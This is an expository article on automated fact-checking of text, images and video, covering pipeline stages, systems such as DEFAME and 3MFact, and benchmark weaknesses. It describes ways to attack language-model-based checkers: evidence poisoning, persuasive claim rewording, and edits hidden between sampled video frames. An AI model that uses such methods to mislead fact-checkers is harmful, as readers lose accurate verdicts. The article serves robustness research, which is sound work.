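# Fact-checking text, images and video, and its robustness to cross-modal attacks

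## How automated fact-checking works and what an attack on it is

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to find a factual claim, retrieve evidence about it, give a verdict and justify that verdict. Organisations such as PolitiFact do this work by hand, and one claim may take a professional several hours or days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). Most research on automating it has dealt with written claims and written evidence. However, of the 9,255 real claims examined in *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2023), 28.68% either contained images, video or audio or needed them for the check. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher estimate, about 80% of online claims. The two figures come from different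 samples and neither is definitive, but even by the lower one, a text-only checker cannot handle over a quarter of the claims it would need to check.

Newer fact-checkers therefore accept pictures, and some accept video. Each added modality (a form in which content comes: text, image, video or audio) also gives an attacker another way in. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, 2026) states that giving a language model visual input "substantially expands the attack surface". Yet *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 53 attacks on fact-checkers and reports that most of them target text. Researchers do attack other kinds of model through pictures. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on general-purpose models, found a substantial portion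 of the work in image-and-text settings, with audio and video less common. Few experiments have tested image attacks on fact-checkers that accept images. It remains largely unknown how such a checker would hold up against someone who altered the picture, or who exploited the way the system relates the picture to the words (a cross-modal attack).

### The four stages

Take a short written claim: "Harvard University dates from 1836." The university in fact dates from 1636.

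Automated fact-checking begins with claim detection, which picks out the statements worth checking. Guo and colleagues describe two tests researchers have used. The first depends on whether the public would want to know if the statement is true, which is subjective and changes with the news. The second depends only on whether readily available evidence could settle it. "I woke up at 7 am today" fails the second test because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" fails it because it is an opinion. The Harvard claim easily passes the second test but may not pass the first.

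The next stage is evidence retrieval, in which the software searches an encyclopedia, a fixed collection of documents or the open web for passages that bear on the claim. In this example, it should find a page giving the date 1636. This stage separates fact-checking from misinformation detection, which classifies a post as true or false, often from the post alone. Researchers often fail to distinguish the two. *Show Me the Work* (2025) cites a content analysis in which only 31% of papers that set out to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence. Guo and colleagues object to classifying claims without evidence because a classifier that relies on surface patterns has no access to the state of the world, and so misses well-written falsehoods, whether written by a person or a language model.

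The verdict comes from comparing the claim with the evidence. The usual labels come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators marked each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The Harvard claim should get "refuted". Some schemes use only true and false, and others use degrees of truthfulness. Cao and colleagues ran a shared task (an open competition on a common dataset) that adds a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

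Guo and colleagues recommend the weaker label "supported" instead of "true" because the system often doesn't assess the evidence itself. Most systems treat some source as reliable, define evidence as whatever they can retrieve from it, and define veracity as agreement with that evidence. If the source gives 1836, then "supported" is the correct output by the system's own definition. Much of the discussion of attacks below depends on this definition.

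The last step is the justification, which explains the verdict to the reader. Listing the retrieved passages is a weak justification because it does not show how they lead to the verdict. A better one would quote the page that gives 1636 and point out that the two dates conflict. Guo and colleagues also distinguish how convincing an explanation is from how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, and an explanation that reads well can accompany a wrong verdict.

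A system can also reach the right verdict from the wrong evidence. The best system that Thorne and colleagues built in 2018, an early baseline, labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to provide the correct evidence. Because of this gap, later evaluations often score the evidence along with the verdict.

### Vision-language models and search by similarity

A current system can handle several of these stages in a single model call. Ullrich and Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, describe an image-and-text fact-checker that placed third in the AVerImaTeC shared task. It gathers sources with two search modules, then sends the claim, its images and the retrieved text to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in one call, which returns the evidence, the verdict and the justification.

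GPT-5.1 serves here as a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides such models into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. In a common design, the encoder cuts the picture into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers). It then adjusts each vector based on the others, so that the vectors carry both local detail and the overall layout. The connecting mechanism lets the language model use these vectors alongside those that represent words, and the language model writes its answer one piece at a time. Because the language model in this design gets information about the photograph only through the encoder, an error in the encoding carries over into the reasoning.

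Vectors also let a system compare a picture with a sentence. A shared embedding is a numerical space in which matching images and texts lie close together. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. *Generative Models* (2026) gives the example of the words "a photo of a cat" and a real picture of a cat, which end up with very similar vectors.

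Training produces this arrangement. Given N images with their N captions, the software scores every image against every caption, which makes an N by N table. With 100 pairs the table has 10,000 entries, of which 100 are true matches and 9,900 are mismatches. Training pushes the scores of the matches up and those of the mismatches down. The score is the cosine similarity that *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the original CLIP paper, uses to compare images with texts. For an image vector u and a text vector v,

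cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Retrieval by similarity uses the same idea as a search engine. In the text half of their system, Ullrich and Drchal cut the available documents into segments of 2,048 characters and compute a vector for each. They compute another for the claim, take the 20 nearest segments, and keep seven that are close to the claim without repeating one another. That embedding covers text only. For pictures, the baseline system of Cao and colleagues uses CLIP: where a question calls for an image as its answer, the software compares the text of the query with the stored images and takes the two closest. (Much of the same baseline still relies on older word matching, so similarity search is common but not universal.)

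Similarity roughly measures whether two things are about the same subject, not whether they are true. A page that says Harvard was founded in 1636 and a page that says 1836 would both lie near the example claim, and the false page might well lie nearer because it repeats the claim almost word for word.

### What makes a failure an attack

Automated fact-checkers can fail by accident, such as when the search misses the right page, the page is out of date, or the model misreads a table. In an adversarial attack, somebody chooses the input or the evidence to make the checker fail. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original but shifts the model's prediction to the one the attacker chose. It calls the wider category "deliberate interference" with a system.

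Ordinary misinformation is aimed at readers. Someone who posts the Harvard claim, whether mistaken or lying, has not attacked a fact-checker, even if the software happens to return "supported". An attack also need not involve a false claim, because an attacker may want the checker to reject a true one. Attacks and ordinary misinformation can still use the same rhetoric. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, had a language model reword claims with 15 persuasion techniques of the kind that disinformation campaigns already use on people.

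An attack on a claim also has to leave the claim's meaning alone. If an attacker changes 1836 to 1636, the verdict flips from "refuted" to "supported", but the new verdict is correct and nothing has failed. Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, write the fact-checker as

f(c, E(c)) = (y, j),

where c is the claim, E(c) the evidence that the system retrieves for it, y the verdict and j the justification. The attacker replaces c with a reworded claim c′. The attack counts only if the verdict comes out wrong while the distance in meaning between c and c′ stays below a set threshold. They also require that the justification still relate to the claim, because an irrelevant one would give the attack away to a human reader. The formula brings out something easy to miss, which is that c appears twice. Rewording the claim changes what the system judges and also what it retrieves.

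The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. A black-box attack assumes little or no knowledge, though the attacker can perhaps submit inputs and read the outputs, as any user could. NIST places a range of gray-box attacks between them, such as those in which the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the type of test, because white-box tests show how bad the worst case could be, while black-box tests are closer to what an outsider could do. An attacker may also know more about one part of a fact-checker than another. For example, they might have a full copy of the search model, if it is public, but know nothing about the model that gives the verdict. Liu and colleagues therefore record access to the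 two parts separately.

Researchers usually measure an attack's effect by the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly judged claims whose verdict the attack changes to the one the attacker wanted. Counting only claims the checker had judged correctly excludes errors it made before the attack. Suppose a checker correctly refutes 80 out of 100 false claims, and an attacker wants it to label them as supported. After the attack, it labels 20 of the 80 as supported and another 12 as "not enough information". The attack success rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%, though a researcher who divided by all 100 claims would report 20%. Liu and colleagues list a second measure, the system fail rate, which counts every wrong verdict the attack causes. Here it is 32 out of 80, or 40%. If the checker still gets the other 20 claims wrong, its accuracy drops from 80% to 48%. Because one experiment can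 produce all of these figures, headline results from different papers are hard to compare.

### Where an attack on text can strike

Liu and colleagues sort the known attacks by whether the attacker manipulates the claim, the evidence, or a claim and its evidence as a pair.

A claim attack rewords the statement being checked. In one example from the survey, "Harvard University" becomes "university", so the claim reads "The university dates from 1836". A person who had seen the surrounding post could still follow it, but the name most useful for finding evidence is gone. The vaguer sentence is arguably no longer quite the same claim. This objection comes up often with claim attacks, which is why it is so important to test whether the rewording preserves the meaning.

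An evidence attack tampers with the evidence a fact-checking system retrieves and leaves the claim unchanged. For example, an attacker might add a page that says Harvard was founded in 1836 to the collection the system searches, or delete the sentence with the real date from a page already there. Adding false material is called evidence poisoning. After either change, the system may work as designed and still return the wrong answer, because it checks the claim only against the evidence it retrieves.

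Pair attacks are the odd ones out. They grew from a weakness in FEVER: certain wordings in a claim, such as "did not", went so often with one label that a model could guess the verdict without consulting the evidence. The remedy was to build matched sets in which the claim alone gives nothing away. For the Harvard example, with two of the four rows using invented evidence, such a set looks like this:

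| Claim | Evidence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard dates from 1836 | Harvard dates from 1636 | Refuted |
| Harvard dates from 1636 | Harvard dates from 1836 | Refuted |
| Harvard dates from 1836 | Harvard dates from 1836 | Supported |
| Harvard dates from 1636 | Harvard dates from 1636 | Supported |

Each claim appears once with each verdict, so a model that ignores the evidence can do no better than chance. The pairs are better described as a test of whether a model uses its evidence than as an attack in the everyday sense, because nobody posting on a social network supplies both the claim and the evidence in this form.

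Ou and colleagues argue that claim attacks are the most realistic of the three because the attacker only needs to control the claim, while the others usually require some control over the evidence source or the construction of the dataset. This seems right for a checker that searches a closed, curated collection. It is less clearly right for one that searches the open web, where anyone can publish a page, although the attacker would still need to get the fact-checker to retrieve it.

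## Checking a claim made of words and a picture

Suppose someone posts a photograph of people wading past shopfronts in brown water, with the caption "Norford city centre last week". The photograph is real, but it shows a 2019 flood in another city, Westbridge. Both cities are invented for this example.

Neither the caption nor the photograph is enough on its own to judge the post. A text-only checker receives only the caption, and if Norford did flood last week, it finds news reports and correctly returns "supported". An image-only checker looks for signs of editing, finds none, and correctly reports that the photograph is authentic. The post is false because pairing the two implies that the photograph shows Norford last week, and to test that, a system has to find out where and when the photograph originated. Researchers use the term "out-of-context image" for an unaltered image presented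 as showing something it does not show.

### Manipulated, out of context, or untrue

Akhtar and colleagues divide the verdict on a post like this into three judgements: whether anyone manipulated the content, whether the content is out of context, and whether the claim is true. It is tempting to treat these as one question, but the answers can differ. People sometimes attach a manipulated picture to a correct claim to make it more credible, for instance. Small changes to the Norford post produce several combinations:

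| Post | Picture manipulated? | Picture out of context? | Written claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norford flooded; the post uses the Westbridge photograph | No | Yes | Yes |
| Norford stayed dry; the post uses the Westbridge photograph | No | Yes | No |
| Norford flooded; the post uses an AI-generated picture of the flood | Yes | Does not arise | Yes |
| Norford flooded; the post uses a real photograph of it and an invented death toll | No | No | No |

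A checker that returns one label has to merge the three answers, so the label depends on the convention for merging them. In *AVerImaTeC*, a dataset of real image-text claims, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2025) treat misuse of the image as enough to label a claim "refuted". Under that rule, the post in the top row is refuted even though its text is true. They also left out claims with manipulated pictures, so a high score on their data doesn't show whether a system can spot a fabricated picture of a flood.

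There is some reason to concentrate on a picture's context. In *AMMEBA*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) had human raters review 135,838 English-language fact checks. They found that the most common image manipulation was a false statement about what a picture shows, often with the picture unaltered. AI-generated pictures were rare until spring 2023 and then increased sharply. Data collection stopped that November, so the balance may have changed since.

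In the same study, Dufour and colleagues put the share of recent fact-checked claims involving media at about 80%. Akhtar and colleagues had reported 28.68% in 2023, made up of 20.07% with images, 8.06% with video and 0.55% with audio. The 80% figure is the one given earlier for "online claims", but it describes false or doubtful claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, not everything people post. Dufour and colleagues counted a claim if removing the media would make it incoherent, much less effective or short of evidence. Akhtar and colleagues counted claims that contained non-text material or needed it for the check, which doesn't seem much narrower. Their sample came from AVeriTeC, a dataset built for checking written claims, which may explain part of the gap.

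### From the post to the verdict

Current systems differ a good deal in design, but most of them go through roughly the same steps.

The system begins by extracting a claim that makes sense without the post around it. "Norford city centre last week" is not a full sentence, and "last week" is unclear without the date of posting. In *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model rewrites the post as a self-contained claim. It then lists the names involved, any text visible in the picture, and the who, what, where, when and why, and uses all of this to write search queries. A legible shop sign in the flood photograph could help with this search.

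The next step is reverse image search, which takes the picture as the query and returns web pages that contain the same or a similar picture. For the Norford post, a good result would be a 2019 page from a Westbridge newspaper, because a photograph that was online in 2019 cannot show last week's flood. If the search finds no earlier copy, the photograph may be new, or the search engine may never have indexed an older page that contains it.

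Professional fact-checkers rely heavily on reverse image search, which played a part in checking 67.3% of the claims in the AVerImaTeC test set. Cao and colleagues, reviewing the 2026 shared task on that dataset, recommend using more than one search engine because a single one may return no relevant page. Ullrich and Drchal's system, for example, added Google Lens to the results the organisers had already collected.

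The system also runs an ordinary text search, which in this case would find reports about flooding in Norford. It then compares the sources with the post and with one another. Here the text results support the caption and the image results contradict it, so the system has to recognise that one set of pages is about the flooding and the other is about the photo. If it only counted supporting pages, it might well return "supported", but if it put the dates together, it would return "refuted" and cite the 2019 page.

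Researchers who test such systems usually block fact-checking websites and any page published after the claim, because the search could otherwise find somebody else's verdict.

### DEFAME

Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024), in *DEFAME*, built a checker in which a vision-language model plans its own investigation. Systems of this sort are often called agents, because the model chooses which tools to run instead of following a fixed sequence. (DEFAME comes up again later as the target of an attack.) The main version uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and keeps a running report, which the model receives afresh at each stage. There are six:

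1. The model plans which tools to use. It can choose web search, image search from a written query, reverse image search, and geolocation, which estimates the countries a picture most probably comes from.
2. The software runs those tools. On the open web, each search returns up to three pages, and the software downloads their pictures as well as their text.
3. The model summarises the useful results in the report and discards the rest.
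4. It reasons through the claim against this evidence and notes what is still missing.
5. It picks a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", the process returns to planning, for at most three rounds.
6. It writes a short justification with links to the sources.

For the Norford post, the first round might be a reverse image search and a web search. If the image search returned nothing, the model could look for pictures of last week's flood in the second round and compare the streets. Geolocation would help only if the two cities were in different countries, and even then it might be wrong. When Braun and colleagues gave the system a real photograph of the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, after he was shot in 2024, the geolocation tool suggested Poland or the Czech Republic. The model gave this little weight and correctly judged the claim to be supported, based on news reports.

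Braun and colleagues tested DEFAME on several datasets. On VERITE, a set of 1,001 image-text pairs, it separated true from false with 83.9% accuracy. About two-thirds of the pairs are false, so a program that always answered "false" would get 66%. They also assembled 300 claims, 140 of them with pictures, that appeared after GPT-4o's training data ended. DEFAME labelled 69.7% of these correctly, while GPT-4o without search got 35.2%. So on new events most of the performance comes from the evidence rather than from what the model already knows, which makes the evidence worth attacking.

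They then removed the tools one at a time. Without reverse image search, accuracy on VERITE fell from 83.9% to 73.7%, a larger drop than for any other tool. Without web search, it fell only to 81.8%. On the 300 newer claims, over half of which have no picture, removing web search lowered accuracy by ten points, compared with just under six for reverse image search.

In a review of 119 wrong verdicts, the most common error was confusing neighbouring labels such as "refuted" and "misleading", which is fairly harmless. In other cases the system ran out of attempts before it found the evidence, often because the evidence was in a video or behind restricted access. Some verdicts were counted as wrong because of mistakes in the dataset.

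The most relevant error here is what Braun and colleagues call premature judgement. DEFAME sometimes returned "supported" as soon as it found any picture that matched the words, even if it was not the picture in the post. In the flood example, it would find a genuine photograph of Norford under water and approve the post without establishing where the posted photograph came from. This error can happen without an attack, but it suggests a weakness that an attacker might exploit.

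### AVerImaTeC and the 2026 shared task

The AVerImaTeC dataset contains 1,297 claims taken from fact-checking articles. Annotators turned the reasoning in each article into questions and answers, using only web evidence from before the claim. A different annotator then had to reach the same verdict from the questions and answers alone, and the claim was dropped if the two could not be reconciled. When new annotators repeated the process on 100 claims, their agreement on the verdict was 0.742 by a measure designed for unbalanced labels (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) and 0.450 by a more traditional one. The lower figure suggests that some verdicts are matters of judgement.

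One of the claims required reasoning well beyond matching pictures. A 2020 Facebook post showed Kamala Harris "with her parents" and stated that she was not a black American. A search dated the photograph to 2016. Text evidence showed that Harris's mother died in 2009, so the woman beside her could not be her mother, and a further source identified the couple as supporters at a charity gala. The statement about her ethnicity was also false, but checking it required separate evidence about her parents' origins.

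Six teams took part in the final test of the shared task at the FEVER workshop in March 2026, which used 352 claims. The organisers counted a verdict as correct only if the system had also found enough of the evidence that human annotators had used (a recall score of at least 0.3). The winning team, HUMANE, whose system ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.5455, or 192 claims. The organisers' baseline, which ran on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.1136, or 40 claims.

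The system in *Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova et al., 2026) came second with 0.5369. It takes the opposite approach to DEFAME, running every retrieval method on every claim and pooling the results, out of concern that choosing the wrong tool early could spoil every later step. With Gemini 3 Pro, this took almost six minutes per claim. On the development set, 90.1% of its labels were correct, but only 44.7% of its verdicts counted when adequate evidence was also required.

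A program that answered "refuted" every time would have beaten the 90.1%, because 92.8% of the claims in that set are false. Fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods. The test set is somewhat better balanced, with 78.1% refuted, but it has only about 49 supported claims, so it offers little evidence on whether a checker, under attack or not, wrongly rejects true posts. All the systems also did badly on claims with insufficient evidence. HUMANE got none of these right, and the baseline scored best, at 0.19.

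The evidence requirement is a sensible correction, but it relies on another language model to compare a system's evidence with the human reference. To check this comparison, the organisers asked participants to rate the evidence by hand. Scores for how fully the evidence covered the reference had a correlation of about 0.50 between two human raters, and about 0.31 between humans and the automatic score. For HUMANE's evidence, the correlation between humans and the automatic score was 0.06. HUMANE had submitted only text, whereas the reference sometimes included pictures, which the human raters often thought unnecessary. The human ratings broadly agreed with the final ranking of the teams, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any individual score.

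### Posts as people write them

AVerImaTeC gives a system a tidied claim with the missing context filled in. Real posts are rarely as tidy or complete, and two datasets from 2026 keep posts closer to their original form.

In *RW-Post*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) began with 13,000 articles from the fact-checking site Snopes and recovered the social-media posts behind them. The main dataset has 1,520 posts, each with a picture, a label of true, false or unproven, and the evidence cited in the Snopes article. They also built a checker called AgentFact, which splits the work among five components. Its image component makes the three judgements from the start of this section more explicitly than most checkers do. It runs a reverse image search and sorts the results into near-copies, other pictures of the same event and unrelated pictures. It compares the post's picture with the first two groups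 to find tampering, and compares the caption with the text on the pages where those two groups of pictures appeared. It also runs a separate detector for AI-generated images.

On the open web, AgentFact labelled 57.8% of the 1,268 test posts correctly, and DEFAME labelled 46.5%. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the DEFAME figure is not comparable with Braun and colleagues' results on GPT-4o, and newer models may do better. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the text of the posts together with the evidence from the Snopes articles, its accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 30.6% for the text alone. It seems that finding the right evidence is a bigger obstacle than reasoning about it. The comparison probably exaggerates this, because evidence taken from a finished fact check has already been selected to support the verdict. (Whether the picture itself helps the model reach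 a verdict is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

The characteristic error is what Xu and colleagues call weak contextual grounding. One post claimed to show 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. AgentFact correctly answered "false", but its evidence included a stock-photo search page titled "3,619 Death Row Inmate Stock Photos", which proves nothing about this picture. The human fact-checker had found the original caption, which described the people as convicted criminals at a 2004 sentencing rally in Wenzhou. AgentFact detected that some words did not match but did not identify what the photograph showed. A different stock-photo page could presumably have changed its answer.

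Papadopoulos and colleagues built X-POSE, a dataset of 5,704 image-text posts from X, almost evenly divided between accurate and misleading. The labels come from Community Notes, the system in which X users annotate one another's posts. They excluded manipulated and AI-generated pictures, so X-POSE, like AVerImaTeC, mainly tests context and truth.

Their checker, TRENT, is not an agent. It is a small network that receives the post and the evidence already retrieved, all converted to vectors by CLIP, the image-and-text encoder described earlier. It compares the post's text with all the evidence, the picture with all the evidence, and the text with the picture, hence the "triangulation" of the title. In each comparison, let a be the vector for the text or picture and b a vector summarising what it is being compared with. TRENT combines them as

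R(a, b) = [a; b; |a − b|; a ⊙ b],

which places four things side by side: both vectors, the absolute difference between them at each position, and their product at each position. The differences give the network a way to register contradiction and the products a way to register agreement. Training on labelled posts determines how much each should count.

TRENT scored 63.1% on the test posts in macro-F1, which gives both labels equal weight. Guessing would score about 50%. Large models given the same evidence did no better, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring 61.3%, GPT-5.4 Mini 57.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 57.2%. The test set has only 557 posts, so the gap between TRENT and Gemini could easily be chance, and TRENT had the advantage of training on similar posts. None of these scores is good, even though the large models are recent.

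Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. One post joked that a politician behind bulletproof glass looked frozen in an ice cube. A user's note flagged it as misinformation, but only 3.6% of raters found the note helpful. On the 120 test posts whose notes had at least 90% approval, TRENT's score rose to 70.8%. It fell to 60.1% in a stricter test that used posts newer than the training posts and only evidence published before each post.

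Other errors come from the evidence. One post mocked students at Columbia University for misspelling "Palestine", but the photograph showed the University of Ottawa. The retrieval stage found an article from an unreliable website that repeated the Columbia story, and the system judged the post accurate. Papadopoulos and colleagues use a database of media ratings to remove low-credibility sources, but 18,536 of the 44,559 pages they retrieved had no rating. The Columbia article had the same effect as evidence poisoning, although nobody had planted it for the system to find.

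### Why artificial mismatches are a poor test

Much of the earlier research used NewsCLIPpings, a dataset of 988,283 image-text pairs. Software created its false examples by pairing a news photograph with the caption of a different but related story. This method produces very large numbers of out-of-context images whose labels are certain, without manual labelling. Several systems now score around 90% on the dataset.

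Those scores do not carry over to real posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran some of the same methods on a version of NewsCLIPpings with web evidence added and on X-POSE, training the methods on X-POSE for the second test:

| Method | NewsCLIPpings with evidence (%) | X-POSE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, which only measures similarity | 90.0 | 53.4 |
| RED-DOT | 90.3 | 61.6 |
| TRENT | 92.5 | 63.1 |

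MUSE measures how closely the text, the picture and the retrieved material resemble one another. It can score 90% without reasoning about facts because of how the pairs were made. In a true pair, the photograph still has its original caption, and a web search often finds the original article with almost the same words. In a false pair, the search finds the photograph with a different caption. MUSE therefore only has to compare the given caption with the one online.

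This shortcut does not work on real posts. An honest person who photographs a flood writes their own caption, which matches nothing on the web. The person who posts the Westbridge photograph as Norford has chosen it because it looks like what the caption describes. Dufour and colleagues similarly criticize other datasets built by shuffling captions, because their pairs lack the intent and careful selection of real deception. The borrowed caption was presumably true of its own story, so most of these pairs also contain no written falsehood, and a system could do well on them without checking any facts.

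VERITE also has this problem, even though it contains real examples as well as constructed ones. MUSE scores 80.5% there, above the 78.4% that Papadopoulos and colleagues list for DEFAME. DEFAME's results on VERITE are therefore weaker evidence of fact-checking ability than they first appear, though the comparison doesn't show that MUSE is the better fact-checker.

A low score on NewsCLIPpings is also hard to interpret. When Xu and colleagues tested AgentFact on it, accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 60.8% for DEFAME and 86.5% for a detector trained on NewsCLIPpings. The trained detector scored highest, although it has no way to check whether Norford flooded. Attack results call for the same caution. If an altered picture fools a detector trained on these pairs, the experiment shows that an attacker can disturb a measure of similarity, but a system that looks up where the photograph came from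 might still give the right answer.

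## What video and sound add to the check

A clip of the Norford flood would give a checker more evidence than a photograph does, because it may include speech and captions and it shows events in order. But few checkers process a whole video. Most reduce it to some still frames and some text, so anything left out cannot affect the verdict.

### From a clip to frames and text

A one-minute clip at 25 frames per second has 1,500 frames. *From Cheap Fakes to Pure Synthesis* (Luo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) keeps 16 of them, evenly spaced. *Pioneering Explainable Video Fact-Checking with a New Dataset and Multi-role Multimodal Model* (Niu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps seven that software selects as representative. Anything between the chosen frames goes unseen. Suppose an editor inserts a shot lasting d seconds at a random point, and the sampled frames are g seconds apart. If d is smaller than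 g, the chance that a sampled frame falls inside the shot is d/g. Sixteen frames from a five-minute video are about 19 seconds apart, so a five-second insertion would go unseen roughly three times in four.

Sampling more frames helps only up to a point. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EVID-Bench, a set of 222 doctored videos, and tests nine models on it with web search. The two models tested with different numbers of frames, GPT-5.5 and Qwen-3.5-Plus, both did better with 64 than with 32 or 128. At 128, small visual differences distracted them from the video's overall story. Sampling more frames also cannot recover footage that an editor has removed.

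Speech usually reaches the checker as a transcript, which can contain evidence that the frames lack. One clip in Niu and colleagues' data came with the claim that it showed an F-18 fighter breaking the sound barrier at an air show. The white cone around the aircraft was a natural vapour effect that could be mistaken for proof, but the transcript contains the words "not to exceed the speed of sound". A transcript records only the words, though. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their transcript-based system overlooks acoustic features and any traces of an AI-generated voice. It presumably also loses accents and background noise that might help to show where a clip was recorded.

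For words on the screen, Akhtar and colleagues describe optical character recognition, which converts pictured text into ordinary text, as the common method. In a video it can only read the frames it receives, so it may miss a caption that appears briefly. It also can't tell whether a broadcaster or the person who uploaded the clip added the caption. Yu and colleagues found that titles, brand names and slogans often drew the models away from the actual manipulation. (Attackers can exploit both speech and on-screen text, as a later section describes.)

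The order of events is also easy to lose. If a man is hit and then hits back, swapping the two shots makes him look like the aggressor, though every frame is genuine. A written summary of the frames might mention both blows and still not help detect the swap. GPT-5.5 identified 55% of the false points annotators listed for videos that reversed cause and effect this way, compared with 99% for videos where editors had added other footage to exaggerate or play down an event.

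The last step is finding the original footage, and the methods used for photographs work poorly here. Reverse image search requires the system to choose frames from the video. Yu and colleagues ran Google Lens on 16 frames per video and looked at the top ten results for each frame. This found 26% of the source videos, while written queries found up to 60% with no more than six candidate videos to examine. Part of the difference may be because the sources came mainly from YouTube, where a text search can match titles and descriptions.

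### Four kinds of misleading video

The evidence a checker needs depends on how the video misleads. In these invented examples, the mayor of Norford really did speak about the flood:

| Kind of video | Example | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Real footage, wrongly described | The 2019 Westbridge flood, captioned "Norford last week" | An earlier copy with its date and place |
| Real footage, misleadingly cut | The mayor says "We will close the shelters once the river falls", and the clip stops after "shelters" | A longer recording of the same speech |
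| Altered face or voice | The mayor's real press conference, with a cloned voice announcing that a dam has failed | The unaltered recording, or one from another camera |
| Fully generated video | A flooded Norford street that nobody filmed | Independent records of that place and time, together with signs of generation in the clip |

The top row is the video equivalent of an out-of-context image, and finding an earlier copy is usually enough to detect it. For a misleading cut, the system must also compare the two versions and notice what is missing. Yu and colleagues report that their system often stopped once it had found a matching source, before establishing what the edit changed. DEFAME's premature judgement, described earlier, is a similar mistake.

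Fully generated video is hard to check because there is no original to find. A search that finds nothing is consistent with both a generated clip and a genuine new one, and how strongly it counts against the clip depends on the event. A flooded city centre would produce news reports and other people's videos, so their absence would be good evidence against the clip. But an incident in somebody's kitchen would leave no such record whether or not it happened. Luo and colleagues therefore argue that generated videos of obscure or unrecorded events will defeat checkers that depend on search. For those events, "not enough information" may be the right verdict, though it doesn't help readers much.

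The kinds can also mix. Luo and colleagues found a few clips in an older dataset with AI-generated segments spliced into authentic footage, and EVID-Bench includes such mixtures deliberately. Its results suggest which kinds search can settle at present. These are the shares of the listed false points that GPT-5.5, the best of the nine models, identified:

| Manipulation in EVID-Bench | False points identified (%) |
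|---|---|
| Real footage placed in a false context | 88.5 |
| Important parts cut out | 72.9 |
| Generated segment inserted | 16.7 |
| Face replaced | 11.1 |

It identified 61.43% of the points across all 222 videos, and every point in 43.24% of the videos. Yu and colleagues kept only videos whose manipulation neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro could spot from the video alone, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a checker would fail on ordinary posts. Three researchers with editing experience, who were free to search the web, fully explained only 37.04% of a 54-video subset.

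Retrieval failures only partly explain the low scores on altered and generated material. The models often identified a generated segment as extra but attributed it to some other real video. Two detectors that look for visual traces of generation did not solve the problem. In their most sensitive setting, they flagged 55.0% and 78.3% of 60 authentic videos, whereas the search-based system running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 5.0%.

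### TRUE and 3MFact

The task in EVID-Bench is to identify what is wrong with a video. Niu and colleagues study a task closer to ordinary fact-checking, which is to judge whether a written claim is true given the video attached to it. Their dataset, TRUE, has 1,097 true and 1,828 false cases from Snopes, dated 2016 to 2024, with videos under five minutes long. Each case includes the reasons and evidence from the Snopes article. The researchers left out claims with ambiguous ratings such as "unproven". Snopes rated only 52 of the cases "fake", and most of the period predates convincing video generators, so TRUE mainly tests claims about real footage.

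Their checker, 3MFact, turns the video into text and then works much like a text fact-checker:

1. A small vision-language model, MiniCPM-V 2.6, describes the whole video and each of seven keyframes. GPT-4o-mini merges the descriptions into one.
2. GPT-4o-mini decides whether this description, the claim and details such as the video's title and date are enough for a verdict.
3. If they are not, it writes a question. Questions about what the video shows go back to MiniCPM-V, and the others go to a web search.
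4. The answer joins the file, and the process repeats for up to three rounds before the system gives a verdict with reasons.

The search step ranks web pages by a weighted score,

s = 0.25q + 0.25n + 0.5r,

where q is the quality of the website, n how recent the page is and r how relevant it is to the question. The best three pages go forward. The formula is sensible for breaking news but could work against the Norford check. If each part ran from 0 to 1, a 2019 Westbridge newspaper page with q = 0.9, n = 0.2 and r = 0.8 would score 0.675. A new page on an obscure site that repeated the false caption, with q = 0.3, n = 1 and r = 0.9, would score 0.775. The old page is the one that would expose the clip. 3MFact does check afterwards that the selected pages help to answer the question, but a page repeating the caption might well pass.

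On 433 test cases, 3MFact was right 79.63% of the time. Answering "false" every time would give about 62.5%, and MiniCPM-V on its own managed 62.73%. Niu and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

| Version of 3MFact | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 79.63 |
| Without the initial video description | 79.42 |
| Without questions to the video model | 76.18 |
| Without web search | 69.98 |

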